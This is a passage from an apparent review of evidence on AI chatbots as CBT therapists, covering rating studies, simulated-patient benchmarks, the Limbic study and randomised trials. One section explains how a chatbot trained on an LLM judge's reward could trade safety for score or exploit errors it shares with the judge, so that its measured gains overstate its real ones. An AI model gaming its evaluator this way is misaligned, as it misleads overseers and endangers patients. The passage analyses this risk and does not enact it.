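On either account, more skilled therapists should get better results. Researchers have tested this by having experts rate recorded sessions and comparing the ratings with how the clients fared. *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined the results of these studies. The correlation with outcome was 0.07 for competence (how skilfully the therapist worked) and 0.02 for adherence (how closely the therapist followed the prescribed treatment). Neither differed significantly from zero.

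Later reviews found somewhat stronger links. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 62 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between therapist competence and outcomes. In the few studies that accounted for several clients sharing a therapist, the correlation was 0.03. Those studies covered only 517 patients, and their 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so the difference between the two figures may be due to chance. The paper also cites a 2014 review by Zarafonitis-Müller and others of seven CBT studies, which found correlations of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression.

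The alliance predicts outcomes better than competence does in most of these reviews. A 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 72 studies that found a correlation of 0.20 for CBT alone.

Multiplying a correlation by a difference in scores gives the predicted difference in outcomes, with both differences measured in standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.07, one extra standard deviation of competence predicts an outcome 0.07 standard deviations better. The table converts each correlation into PHQ-9 points, again using a standard deviation of 5.

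| What raters or clients scored | Correlation with outcome | Predicted PHQ-9 benefit of one extra standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence (Webb and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.1 points |
| Competence (Webb and colleagues) | 0.07 | 0.35 points |
| Competence (Power and colleagues) | 0.17 | 0.85 points |
| Competence in CBT (Zarafonitis-Müller) | 0.24 | 1.2 points |
| Competence in CBT for depression (Zarafonitis-Müller) | 0.38 | 1.9 points |
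| Alliance in CBT | 0.20 | 1.0 point |
| Alliance in all therapies (Flückiger) | 0.28 | 1.4 points |

Suppose an AI scores 53 on the CTRS and the average therapist scores 40. Bergvall and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.5 among therapists on a revised version of the scale. If the spread on the CTRS is similar, the AI is two standard deviations ahead. At a correlation of 0.07, its clients should end up 0.7 PHQ-9 points better off, which they would hardly notice. At 0.38 the benefit would be a substantial 3.8 points, but that correlation comes from only some of the studies in a set of seven. At 0.07, a five-point benefit would require a lead of 14 standard deviations, or about 93 points, and the maximum CTRS score is 66.

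These correlations may understate how much competence matters. Trials select, train and supervise their therapists, so competence varies little among them, which lowers the correlation. If competence varied twice as much in ordinary practice, with a standard deviation of 13 CTRS points instead of 6.5, a correlation of 0.07 would become about 0.14. But a 13-point difference would then be one standard deviation instead of two, so it would still predict a benefit of 0.7 points.

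Errors in the ratings are a better reason to expect a larger benefit. In the studies that Power and colleagues reviewed, raters assessed about a third of the sessions on average. If half the variation in ratings is error, the correlation with true competence is 0.07 ÷ √0.5, or about 0.10, which is still small.

The correlation may also not reflect cause and effect. A cooperative client can make an ordinary therapist look skilled. Therapists may work hardest with clients who aren't improving, which would hide some of the benefit of skill. Bergvall and colleagues avoided these problems by rating 29 Swedish therapists as they treated an actor. Three-quarters of the therapists passed the competence threshold and their real patients improved considerably, but the more competent therapists did not get better results. With only 85 patients, the study could easily have missed a correlation below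 about 0.3.

Competence may matter mostly at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and others that found no steady relationship between competence and outcome. But the top 10% of therapists had the best results and the bottom 10% had the worst. An AI that made serious mistakes could therefore do much worse than these correlations predict.

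All of these studies rated human therapists. As with licensing exams, skills that go together in people may not go together in a chatbot, which might set perfect agendas but remember nothing. The correlation between CTRS scores and client outcomes could therefore be higher or lower for chatbots, and researchers would have to measure it separately. Until they do, an AI's CTRS score, whether high or mediocre, is weak evidence of whether its clients will recover.

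### Helpers with little training

Trials that replace expert therapists with beginners test more directly how much expertise matters. *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression* (Singla, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports the SUMMIT trial, which randomly assigned a specialist or a non-specialist to each of 1,230 people in the United States and Canada who were pregnant or had recently given birth. The specialists had delivered therapy for at least five years, while the non-specialists had neither a specialised degree nor any experience of mental health care. Both offered weekly sessions of behavioural activation, in which clients plan and resume activities they have dropped.

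After three months, average scores on a 30-point depression scale had fallen from about 16 to 8.9 with specialists and 9.3 with non-specialists. Singla and colleagues had decided in advance to accept results up to 0.89 points worse with non-specialists, and the upper limit of their estimated difference was 0.86, which appears to be a one-sided 95% bound. With the stricter 97.5% bound that many trials use, the limit would be about 0.96 and the non-specialists would narrowly have failed, although they would still have passed in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants. By either bound, the non-specialists' average results were probably less than one point worse.

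Other results suggest that expertise made little difference. Clients rated their alliance with non-specialists at 4.20 out of 5 and with specialists at 4.12, although 61% had wanted a specialist at the start and only 2% a non-specialist. The non-specialists followed the treatment manual more closely, but closer adherence was not associated with better outcomes. Among clients with severe symptoms, the two groups did not differ significantly. Kaliush and Singla (2025) found that suicidal thoughts became less common during treatment with both kinds of provider.

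The trial still involved experts. The non-specialists received structured supervision, and screening sent 22 people to specialised care instead. The trial also had no untreated group. Clients who attended no sessions ended with an average score of 11.0, compared with 9.0 for those who attended at least one. The clients who attended none weren't chosen at random, but if much of the fall from 16 would have happened without therapy, specialists had little room to do better than non-specialists.

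The 2025 trial in Pakistan gave part of the therapist's work to software. It recruited 980 women with depression around childbirth. In half the villages, local mothers with no health care experience visited them with a tablet app, in which animated characters taught the CBT while the visitor provided empathy and support. In the other villages, trained community health workers delivered the Thinking Healthy Programme in the usual way. Three months after the birth, 92.3% of the women with the app and a visitor had recovered, compared with 83.5% of the others. By six months the difference was no longer significant. Neither group saw a specialist therapist, so the trial doesn't show that the app and visitor would match one. But it suggests that software can teach much of the technique while a layperson with some training and supervision provides empathy and support.

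Some internet programs also deliver therapy without a human therapist. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 168 trials with 22,144 patients whose diagnoses were confirmed by interview. Most of the programs ran on the web or a computer, and some included human guidance. Their effect sizes against waiting lists and other inactive controls ranged from 0.57 for post-traumatic stress to 1.18 for specific phobias, with 0.62 for depression. The paper also cites evidence that for several disorders such programs work as well as face-to-face therapy, provided patients are willing to use them. The evidence is less certain for programs without human guidance, and patients were more likely to drop out of the digital treatments than out of the control groups.

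Supervised beginners did nearly as well as experts in a simple treatment for a common problem, and programs far less capable than today's LLMs have helped many patients. AI may therefore match therapists on average symptom relief sooner than a forecaster would expect from the fact that therapy is a complex expert task. These trials are much weaker evidence about the rest of the job, because experts had already chosen the treatment, written the manual and decided who was suitable for it. An unsupervised AI would have to do some of that itself.

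### Whether a program can form an alliance

Even the beginners in SUMMIT could form an ordinary human bond with their clients. In *From Alliance to Nexus*, Brünahl (2026) argues that a relationship with a chatbot is different in kind. Researchers usually measure it with slightly reworded questionnaires about human therapists, but a human alliance includes disagreement. When a therapist's challenge strains the relationship, repairing it can give the client a new insight. A chatbot that agrees with everything may score well on shared goals only because it repeats the client's goals back.

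Brünahl proposes three levels of relationship. At the informational level, a system gives facts and instructions. At the supportive level, it comforts the client and asks follow-up questions but avoids confrontation. At the transformational level, it uses the client's history, challenges the client when necessary and repairs the relationship afterwards. Brünahl would measure an alliance only at the transformational level, which, in this account, no current system has reached.

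Brünahl's warning about questionnaires is sound, but the claim that systems at the lower levels leave clients essentially unchanged is hard to reconcile with the trials of internet programs. Many of these programs do little more than teach and give instructions, which suggests that a program may not need an alliance to reduce symptoms.

Whether a bond with a program can replace the alliance with a human therapist depends on why that alliance correlates with recovery. If trust makes clients more willing to try the homework, trust in a program could have the same effect. If clients improve because another person cares what happens to them, a program could offer this only by misleading them. Early improvement may also explain some of the correlation, because clients who already feel better tend to think well of their therapist.

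There is some evidence that what a therapist says in the moment matters more than rapport built in earlier sessions. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to score 1,573 therapy sessions. Clients revealed slightly more after an empathetic or exploratory remark, but not when the previous session had better rapport. A chatbot can produce such remarks. However, the sessions came from only 37 clients, and the study didn't measure whether they recovered.

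Equal questionnaire scores don't establish that chatbots form the same alliance with clients as human therapists do. Chen and colleagues' rapport scale, taken from a standard alliance measure, includes mutual liking, and it is unclear what that would mean when one side is a program. A better test would be to ask chatbot users about the alliance in the second week, before most of them have improved, and see whether their answers predict later changes in symptoms as well as the answers of human therapists' clients do. About 200 chatbot users would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2. If users who felt close to the chatbot recovered no more often than the rest, the questionnaire would be measuring how pleasant the conversations were.

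## AI and therapists compared on replies and single sessions

Researchers have mostly compared AI with therapists on rated skill, which only weakly predicts whether a therapist's clients recover. Their tests range from multiple-choice questions to whole sessions with live participants. AI has beaten therapists in some comparisons and lost in others, partly because the therapists, raters and conditions differed so much.

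### Knowledge of therapy

CBT-Bench (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests LLMs on tasks taken from CBT. According to the blog post *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* (2026), models handled basic clinical knowledge but struggled with cognitive restructuring, in which a therapist helps a client examine and change a belief. In *TherapyGym* (2026), Huang, Chbeir and colleagues class CBT-Bench as mostly a test of factual recall. Leung and colleagues' review likewise found that LLMs did well most consistently on structured tasks where the wording made the relevant facts explicit.

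Few of these tests include human therapists. Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, gave the same questionnaire to six LLMs from 2024 and eight trainee therapists in Hannover. It began with 20 multiple-choice questions, with 100 answer options in total. Participants gained a point for each option they correctly ticked or left blank and lost a point for each mistake. The LLMs averaged 61 points and the trainees 52, so the LLMs judged about 80% of the options correctly and the trainees 76%. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

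The LLMs had a much clearer lead in the written part. They and the trainees read descriptions of ten moments in therapy, such as a patient crying after failing to complete a difficult task, and wrote what the patient was probably feeling and thinking, how the therapy should continue, and what the therapist should say. Two experts rated the answers without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the LLMs scored 4.33 for empathy and the trainees 3.14. For anticipating the patient's emotions, the scores were 4.69 and 3.36.

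The trainees then attended a five-hour workshop and had five weeks to study the materials, which the LLMs received in their prompt. When both groups retook the test, the trainees' average on the written part rose from 3.18 to 3.72, while the LLMs' barely changed, from 4.21 to 4.28. The trainees closed nearly half the gap, although seeing the questions a second time may have helped them. They had only 90 minutes for the first test, or at most three minutes for each written answer. Because the LLMs were compared with hurried beginners, we can't tell how they would have compared with experienced therapists who had time to think.

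### Replies to patients' messages

*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison. In internet-based CBT, patients work through exercises online and a therapist answers their messages. Lamm and colleagues wrote five messages from invented patients with persistent physical symptoms that other diagnoses didn't explain. Four psychologists, with a median of 12 years' clinical experience, shared the task of replying and took about 18 minutes per message. The LLM was Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024 that a hospital can run on its own computers. Lamm and colleagues used its first reply to each message.

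The 54 clinicians rated the LLM's and the psychologists' replies almost equally for overall quality, with averages of 4.00 and 3.96 out of 5. They rated the psychologists slightly higher for helpfulness (3.93 against 3.85) and the LLM higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08). In their comments, some described the LLM's replies as polished but generic, and at times too empathetic or not challenging enough. For example, a client who writes that she stayed in bed because her back hurt may need both sympathy and a question about whether staying in bed helped.

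The clinicians correctly identified 79% of the psychologists' replies and 63% of the LLM's, so the comparison was only partly blind. Clinicians who dislike AI may have marked down the replies they recognised as the LLM's. Having 54 people rate the same ten replies gives a precise estimate of how good those replies are, but five messages are a very small sample of what patients write.

Comparisons of longer transcripts have produced conflicting results. Florida Tech's *AI or Therapist* describes a 2025 study by Kuhail and colleagues in which 63 therapists couldn't tell AI sessions from human ones and rated the AI sessions higher. In the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025), 75 professionals and trainees used the CTRS to rate one session by ChatGPT and one by a human therapist, and the human scored higher. Because the study used only one transcript of each kind, a different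 therapist or client could have reversed the result. Journalists have paid little attention to such details, as in Greenfield's (2025) article *In a showdown of psychotherapists vs. ChatGPT, the latter wins*.

### Patients played by a model

A good reply to one message doesn't show that a system can conduct a session, where each reply affects what the patient says next. Testing unproven chatbots on thousands of real patients would be expensive and unethical, so researchers often have a second LLM play the patient. In TherapyGym, Huang and colleagues give this LLM a profile that includes the patient's core beliefs, typical thoughts and habits. The patient and the therapist model each speak five times, roughly equivalent to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. A third LLM, the judge, then scores the conversation on the 11 items of the CTRS and checks for four kinds of unsafe behaviour, such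 as recommending medication or ignoring a crisis.

To check the judge, Huang and colleagues had two licensed practitioners rate 116 conversations. The judge's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with theirs. That is moderate agreement, but only slightly below the reliability of 0.59 that an early study of the CTRS found among human raters.

The experts agreed least on guided discovery, the Socratic questioning at the centre of CBT. Their agreement was 0.23, compared with 0.72 for pacing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If experts disagree this much about how well a therapist has guided a client, a benchmark built on their ratings can't measure that skill precisely in either AI or people.

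*PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends simulation to a whole course of 6 to 10 sessions. GPT-5 turns each of 369 case reports from psychology journals into a client profile, a treatment plan and a full set of conversations. The sessions move from assessment to treatment and then to preventing relapse. After each session, GPT-5 writes a summary, updates the profile and plans the next one. LLMs then score the results on 18 measures.

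PsychEval tests abilities that single sessions leave out, such as remembering a client's goals and changing a plan that isn't working. But clinicians tend to publish cases that make a tidy story, and GPT-5 had to invent most of the dialogue. The simulated clients also attend every session, so a system could do well on PsychEval without being able to win back a client who has missed two appointments.

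### Training on simulated patients

Researchers can also use simulated patients to train a chatbot. Huang and colleagues expanded 106 patient profiles to about 13,000. The chatbot talks with each patient several times, and the judge's scores serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. Unlike with a real client, the chatbot can start over with the same patient.

The table shows the scores of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on seven of the skills, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The usual competence threshold of 40 out of 66 is about 0.61 on this scale.

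| Skill | Experts, before training | Experts, after | LLM judge, before | LLM judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting an agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Asking for feedback | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Collaboration | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Pacing | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
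| Focus on key thoughts and behaviours | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Before training, the model was best at understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, but it almost never set an agenda. Models learn to sound sympathetic from ordinary conversation, but people rarely start one by agreeing on what to discuss. Training raised the average expert rating across all the skills it rewarded from 0.15 to 0.57, just below the competence threshold. An even smaller model improved much less, and its interpersonal score didn't improve at all.

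Training covered only nine of the 11 CTRS skills. Huang and colleagues dropped guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques because the experts agreed too little on them. Those two are arguably the skills that most distinguish CBT from a supportive chat.

Each skill can add up to 1 point to the chatbot's reward, and each kind of unsafe behaviour subtracts 0.1. One extra CTRS point on a single skill is worth 0.17, so a chatbot could more than offset the penalty for ignoring a crisis by setting a slightly better agenda. The chatbot became safer anyway, with the rate of safety failures found by human raters falling from 0.38 to 0.20. A developer who planned to let such a chatbot treat people would still want a much heavier penalty for unsafe behaviour.

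### When the patient, the therapist and the judge share a mistake

Another weakness of simulated training is that the chatbot, the patient and the judge are all language models that learned from much of the same text. Suppose they have all picked up the idea that people open up when someone reflects their feelings back to them. The chatbot reflects the patient's feelings, the simulated patient opens up and the judge gives high marks. A real client might find the same reply irritating, but the training would not reveal this.

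Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If two judges each miss 20% of bad sessions, the share that both miss is 4% when their errors are independent and 20% when they make the same errors.

Training can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a chatbot gives too much advice in 10% of sessions and agrees with a harmful belief in another 10%, and a judge detects only the first mistake. If training cuts the first mistake to 2% of sessions and doesn't change the second, measured errors will fall by 80%, but actual errors will fall by only 40%, from 20% of sessions to 12%. If agreeing with clients raises other scores, the second mistake will become more common.

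In the TherapyGym results, the judge scored the untrained model 0.58 for interpersonal effectiveness, while the experts scored it 0.38. But averaged over the seven skills in the table, the judge's scores exceeded the experts' by only 0.01 before training and 0.06 after it. Most of the improvement therefore showed up in the experts' scores too, and only a small part came from the model learning to raise the judge's scores alone. However, the experts were reading conversations with a simulated patient, so they couldn't correct for any unrealistic behaviour by the patient.

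Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used people as both the patients and the judges when they tested their system in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. A psychiatric intake is a first interview where a clinician takes a history, considers possible diagnoses and proposes a plan. The team, mostly at Google, trained a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on simulated patients who revealed important facts only after the model had earned their trust and asked the right questions.

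For the test, 32 psychiatrists played patients by text. Each acted out the same case with the trained and the untrained model, without knowing which was which. Another 15 psychiatrists, who also didn't know, rated the transcripts. The trained model got the higher rating in 46 of 60 cases. The raters judged its list of possible diagnoses appropriate 68.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the untrained model. The model's training on simulated patients therefore carried over to people, at least to psychiatrists following a script.

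The trained model mainly learned to ask more questions. It took a median of 60 turns per interview, while the untrained model took 8. Its ratings rose most for taking a medical history and asking about other symptoms, and least for building a relationship, where the small gain could have been due to chance. The chatbots in the medical studies often asked too few questions, so asking more could help. But a depressed person at home may give up after fifteen questions, even though a psychiatrist who has agreed to play a patient will answer 60.

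LLM judges gave similar results on a larger set of 127 simulated interviews. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, belongs to the same family as the trained model and might favour its style. Schmidgall and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with an OpenAI model and found the same advantage. This rules out a bias specific to Google's models, but not one shared by LLMs in general.

The trained model was still far from expert. On a five-point scale of clinical skill, its average rose from 2.32 to 3.04, barely above "satisfactory". It recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7% of the interviews with psychiatrists, and left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of the simulated ones. The study shows that simulation can make a small model much better at interviewing. But no human clinicians took the same test, so we don't know how often they would have made these mistakes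 or how close the model came to matching a psychiatrist.

### A chatbot and 65 students

In August 2026 PsyPost reported on a study in which Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues tested a chatbot with 65 university students who had mild to moderate difficulties of their own, such as worry, perfectionism or anxiety about giving presentations. Each student had one 30-minute text session with the chatbot, which ran on a local computer. A second model tracked the time and prompted the chatbot to move from getting acquainted to understanding the problem, then to a technique, and finally to closing the session.

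Trained graduate students rated the transcripts for CBT competence. The chatbot averaged 38.1 out of 66 after adjustment and reached the threshold of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Human therapists averaged 40.3 across 18 earlier studies that Herbener and colleagues pooled. In the six best of those studies, the therapists' scores didn't differ significantly from the chatbot's.

Reaching the threshold in 46% of sessions is probably close to the human rate, since an average of 40.3 suggests that human therapists reach it only about half the time. The difference of 2.2 points is also small. Based on the correlations between competence and outcome in earlier studies, it would correspond to a difference of between 0.1 and 0.6 points on the PHQ-9.

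The chatbot beat the human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but it was worse at identifying a student's key beliefs, leading the student to new insights and adapting a technique to the particular person. These results fit those on written replies, where clinicians found the LLM's answers warm but generic. They also suggest that telling a chatbot which stage of the session comes next isn't enough, because the hard part is knowing what to do with a particular person at that stage.

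The comparison with therapists was indirect, relying on earlier studies that may have involved clients with worse problems and raters with different standards. The raters knew they were rating a chatbot, and they had only transcripts, not the recordings that CTRS raters normally use. Herbener told PsyPost that similar scores don't mean the chatbot and the therapists are equally effective, or even equally competent in an absolute sense.

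### The Limbic study

The boldest claim of this kind comes from Limbic, a London company that makes AI tools for mental health services. Its study, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March. The researchers randomly assigned 227 adults to a live text session with an ordinary LLM, the same LLM with Limbic's software added, or a licensed CBT therapist. The LLMs were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Twenty-two expert clinicians then rated the transcripts on the CTRS without knowing which of the three had conducted each session.

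Limbic calls its software a cognitive layer. When a client sends a message, the layer first checks it for signs of risk and for the client's emotional state. Rules written by CBT clinicians track the stage of the session, from setting an agenda through gathering information and formulating the problem to the intervention and closing. Another component, trained on more than 650,000 patient interactions, helps choose the intervention. The LLM drafts a reply, and the layer reviews and corrects it before the client sees it. For example, if a client writes that she has cancelled on her sister again, an LLM alone might immediately offer tips for keeping appointments, while the layer could have it first ask what she was thinking before she cancelled.

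LLMs with the layer scored 43% higher on the CTRS than the same LLMs without it, and also beat the human therapists on every clinical skill the experts rated. The experts preferred the layered version to the plain LLM about 83% of the time. The improvement was similar for all four LLMs, which sceptics can take as evidence that general ability doesn't produce clinical skill by itself, since every model needed the layer. Optimists can reply that the models already had most of the necessary skills and lacked only the ability to judge when to use them, which a more capable model might do without the layer.

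A 43% improvement doesn't show whether either version was competent. If the plain LLMs averaged 28, the layered ones would average 40 and just reach the usual threshold, but if the plain ones averaged 20, the layered ones would average only about 29. Judging their competence therefore depends mostly on the comparison with therapists, which is the weakest part of the study.

Limbic's most striking figure is that 74.3% of the sessions with its AI scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. But according to Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial*, there were only 26 human sessions, conducted by six therapists. The top 10% is therefore two or three sessions, and the figure depends on how good those few were. If the cut-off is the third-best session, its true rank among such therapists' sessions could be anywhere from about the top 2% to the top 25%, given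 random variation alone. The uncertainty is greater still, because sessions by the same therapist tend to be similar.

It is unclear which rating the 74.3% refers to. Rollwage and colleagues' summary attributes it to "clinician wellbeing ratings", while *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* attributes it to the CTRS.

Participants rated their therapeutic relationship with the AI about as highly as others rated theirs with a therapist, with no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that the ratings were truly equal, because there were so few human sessions. If about 100 people used the layered version, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly ±0.4 standard deviations, enough to hide a noticeable preference for human therapists.

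The conditions may also have favoured the AI. Therapists type much more slowly than an LLM generates text, so they may have fitted fewer techniques into a session. They are also used to hearing a client's voice. The layer takes clients through an agenda, a formulation and an intervention, which all count towards a CTRS score. A good therapist might reasonably skip some of these when meeting a stranger for one text chat.

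The neuroscientist Michael Halassa objected that participants knew they were evaluating agents and weren't looking for treatment, according to the same blog post. Emora Health describes the participants as people with symptoms of depression or anxiety, so many probably had real problems to talk about. But it is easier to go along with a therapist's suggestion when nobody will ask next week whether you followed it. Limbic's researchers also led the study, and the company sells the software they tested. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how much this could have biased the scores, but the company still chose the task, the measure and the human comparison.

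Together, the two studies of live sessions make it likely that a well-designed chatbot can conduct a single CBT session by text about as competently as an average therapist, at least with mildly distressed people. Limbic's stronger claim that its AI surpasses the best therapists would need a study of many more therapists, working as they normally do.

### Recovery among Limbic's users

Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 conversations that 8,920 people had with Limbic's products in everyday life. Some used a public wellbeing app in North America. Others were patients in the British health service's talking therapy programme, who used the app alongside treatment from a human therapist. The layer does little during casual conversation and more during structured exercises, so some users had much more exposure to it than others.

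Among the roughly 800 users with symptom records, 51.7% of those with the highest exposure to the layer recovered over about ten weeks, compared with 32.8% of those with less exposure, according to Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. If the layer caused this difference, it helped about 19 more people in every 100 to recover, which would be a large benefit.

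But users' exposure depended on how many structured exercises they did, not on assignment, and people who do more exercises are probably more motivated or less ill to begin with. In a hypothetical example, motivated users recover 60% of the time and others 20%, whatever the software does. If 80% of the high-exposure group are motivated but only a third of the low-exposure group are, 52% of the first group will recover and 33% of the second. These rates match Limbic's result, even though the layer has no effect in this example.

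For the British patients, the human therapist may also explain part of the recovery. A patient who gets on well with her therapist may do more of the app's exercises because the therapist encourages her to, but recover mainly because of the therapy. Limbic could separate these explanations by randomly assigning willing users to the plain LLM or the layered one and following their symptoms for the same ten weeks. It already had both versions for the controlled study.

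## Whether patients treated by AI get better

Several randomised trials have tested whether chatbots reduce symptoms, but only a trial that compares a chatbot with human therapists can show that the chatbot matches them.

### Against a waiting list

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers designed to treat patients. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that the team recruited 210 adults through adverts on Meta's platforms. Participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some got Therabot for four weeks, and the rest were put on a waiting list.

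According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), participants used Therabot for an average of six hours, about as long as eight therapy sessions. Symptoms fell by 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders. These percentages include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot, whereas the effect sizes of 0.63 to 0.90 compare users with people on a waiting list.

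Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, called the results comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. But nobody in the trial saw a therapist, so this compares Therabot's users with patients in other trials, who may have been more severely ill or less keen to try a chatbot. By the same reasoning, Therabot is comparable to older internet programs, which had similar effect sizes in the trials that Harrer and colleagues pooled. Participants rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist, but that comparison also relies on data from outside the trial. Clinicians monitored Therabot's replies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*, so the trial tested a chatbot under professional supervision.

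Much simpler chatbots can also beat a waiting list. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) compared the scripted chatbot Woebot with a waiting list in 184 women who had given birth in the previous six months and had screened positive for depression or anxiety. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety*, women with Woebot were doing better than those on the waiting list within two weeks and still were at six weeks, with large effects. Beating a waiting list is therefore an easy test and only weak evidence that a chatbot matches a professional.

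### When the other group also gets something

The measured benefit of AI treatment is smaller when the comparison group also gets some help. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) offered the chatbot Wysa to people in London who had been referred by their doctors, or had referred themselves, to the British health service for talking therapy. After 12 weeks, average PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 points without it.

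The investigators called the comparison group a waiting list, but patients in both groups averaged nearly six therapy sessions during the trial. The trial therefore tested whether Wysa adds anything to ordinary care, which is harder to show than a benefit over no care. It was also far too small to answer that question. Meinert and colleagues calculated that they needed 393 patients to detect a two-point difference, but they randomised 76 and had final data for 46. After adjustment for starting scores, the result is compatible with Wysa being anywhere from 2.8 points better to 3.4 points worse than ordinary care alone.

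A chatbot built for therapy may not do better than a general one. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to no treatment. ChatMind guides users through structured sessions in which they define a problem and look for a small step towards solving it. The ChatGPT group talked three times a week about whatever was bothering them. Compared with no treatment, both chatbots reduced scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety or on a second depression questionnaire.

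This result gives some support to people who extrapolate from general progress, because ChatGPT had no special training or software for therapy. Limbic's experts, by contrast, strongly preferred sessions in which a clinical layer guided the LLM. Both findings could be right if experts notice qualities that have little effect on symptoms, as the weak link between competence ratings and outcomes suggests. But with 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, or two PHQ-9 points, so ChatMind could be usefully better without the trial detecting it. A smaller share of ChatMind users also completed every session, 39% compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

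The longest trial found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study, which appeared in *JAMA Network Open*. Investigators gave 400 pregnant women and new parents from ethnic and racial minorities in the United States either a maternal health chatbot or a monthly children's book. A year later, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher than the book group on the GAD-7 anxiety scale and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression scale. The 95% confidence intervals exclude a benefit of much more than one point on the PHQ-9 or 0.8 points on the GAD-7.

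This precise result is weak evidence about AI therapy, because the chatbot did not provide therapy and many participants may not have needed it. The chatbot appears to be Rosie, since the study's control group and length match Rosie's trial registration, as reproduced by Syfrah. Rosie answers questions about maternal and infant health and offers a video library. The trial admitted people whether or not they were distressed. In a pilot of 28 Spanish-speaking mothers, *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* reports average PHQ-9 scores of only 3.9 and 2.8 at the start, which leaves little room for improvement. The Woebot trial admitted only mothers with symptoms, which may explain as much of the difference in results as the choice of comparator does.

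### Kai against group therapy

The largest comparison with a human-led treatment took place in Israel in 2025. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Kai is a chatbot on WhatsApp or iMessage that draws on CBT, mindfulness and other approaches. The therapy groups had about 20 members and met weekly for 90 minutes with a licensed clinical psychologist. The trial excluded students who were acutely suicidal or psychotic, and those already receiving therapy or psychiatric medication.

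After 12 weeks, Kai's users did 2.17 points better on the GAD-7 than students in group therapy (95% interval 1.67 to 2.67) and 2.15 points better than those on the waiting list. On the PHQ-9, they did 1.99 points better than those on the waiting list but only 0.68 points better than those in group therapy, and the difference from group therapy was no longer significant after statistical adjustment, according to the French medical site Vidal.

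A second paper on the same trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), reports 977 students and gives the average scores in each group.

| Group | GAD-7 at start | GAD-7 at 12 weeks | PHQ-9 at start | PHQ-9 at 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
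| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

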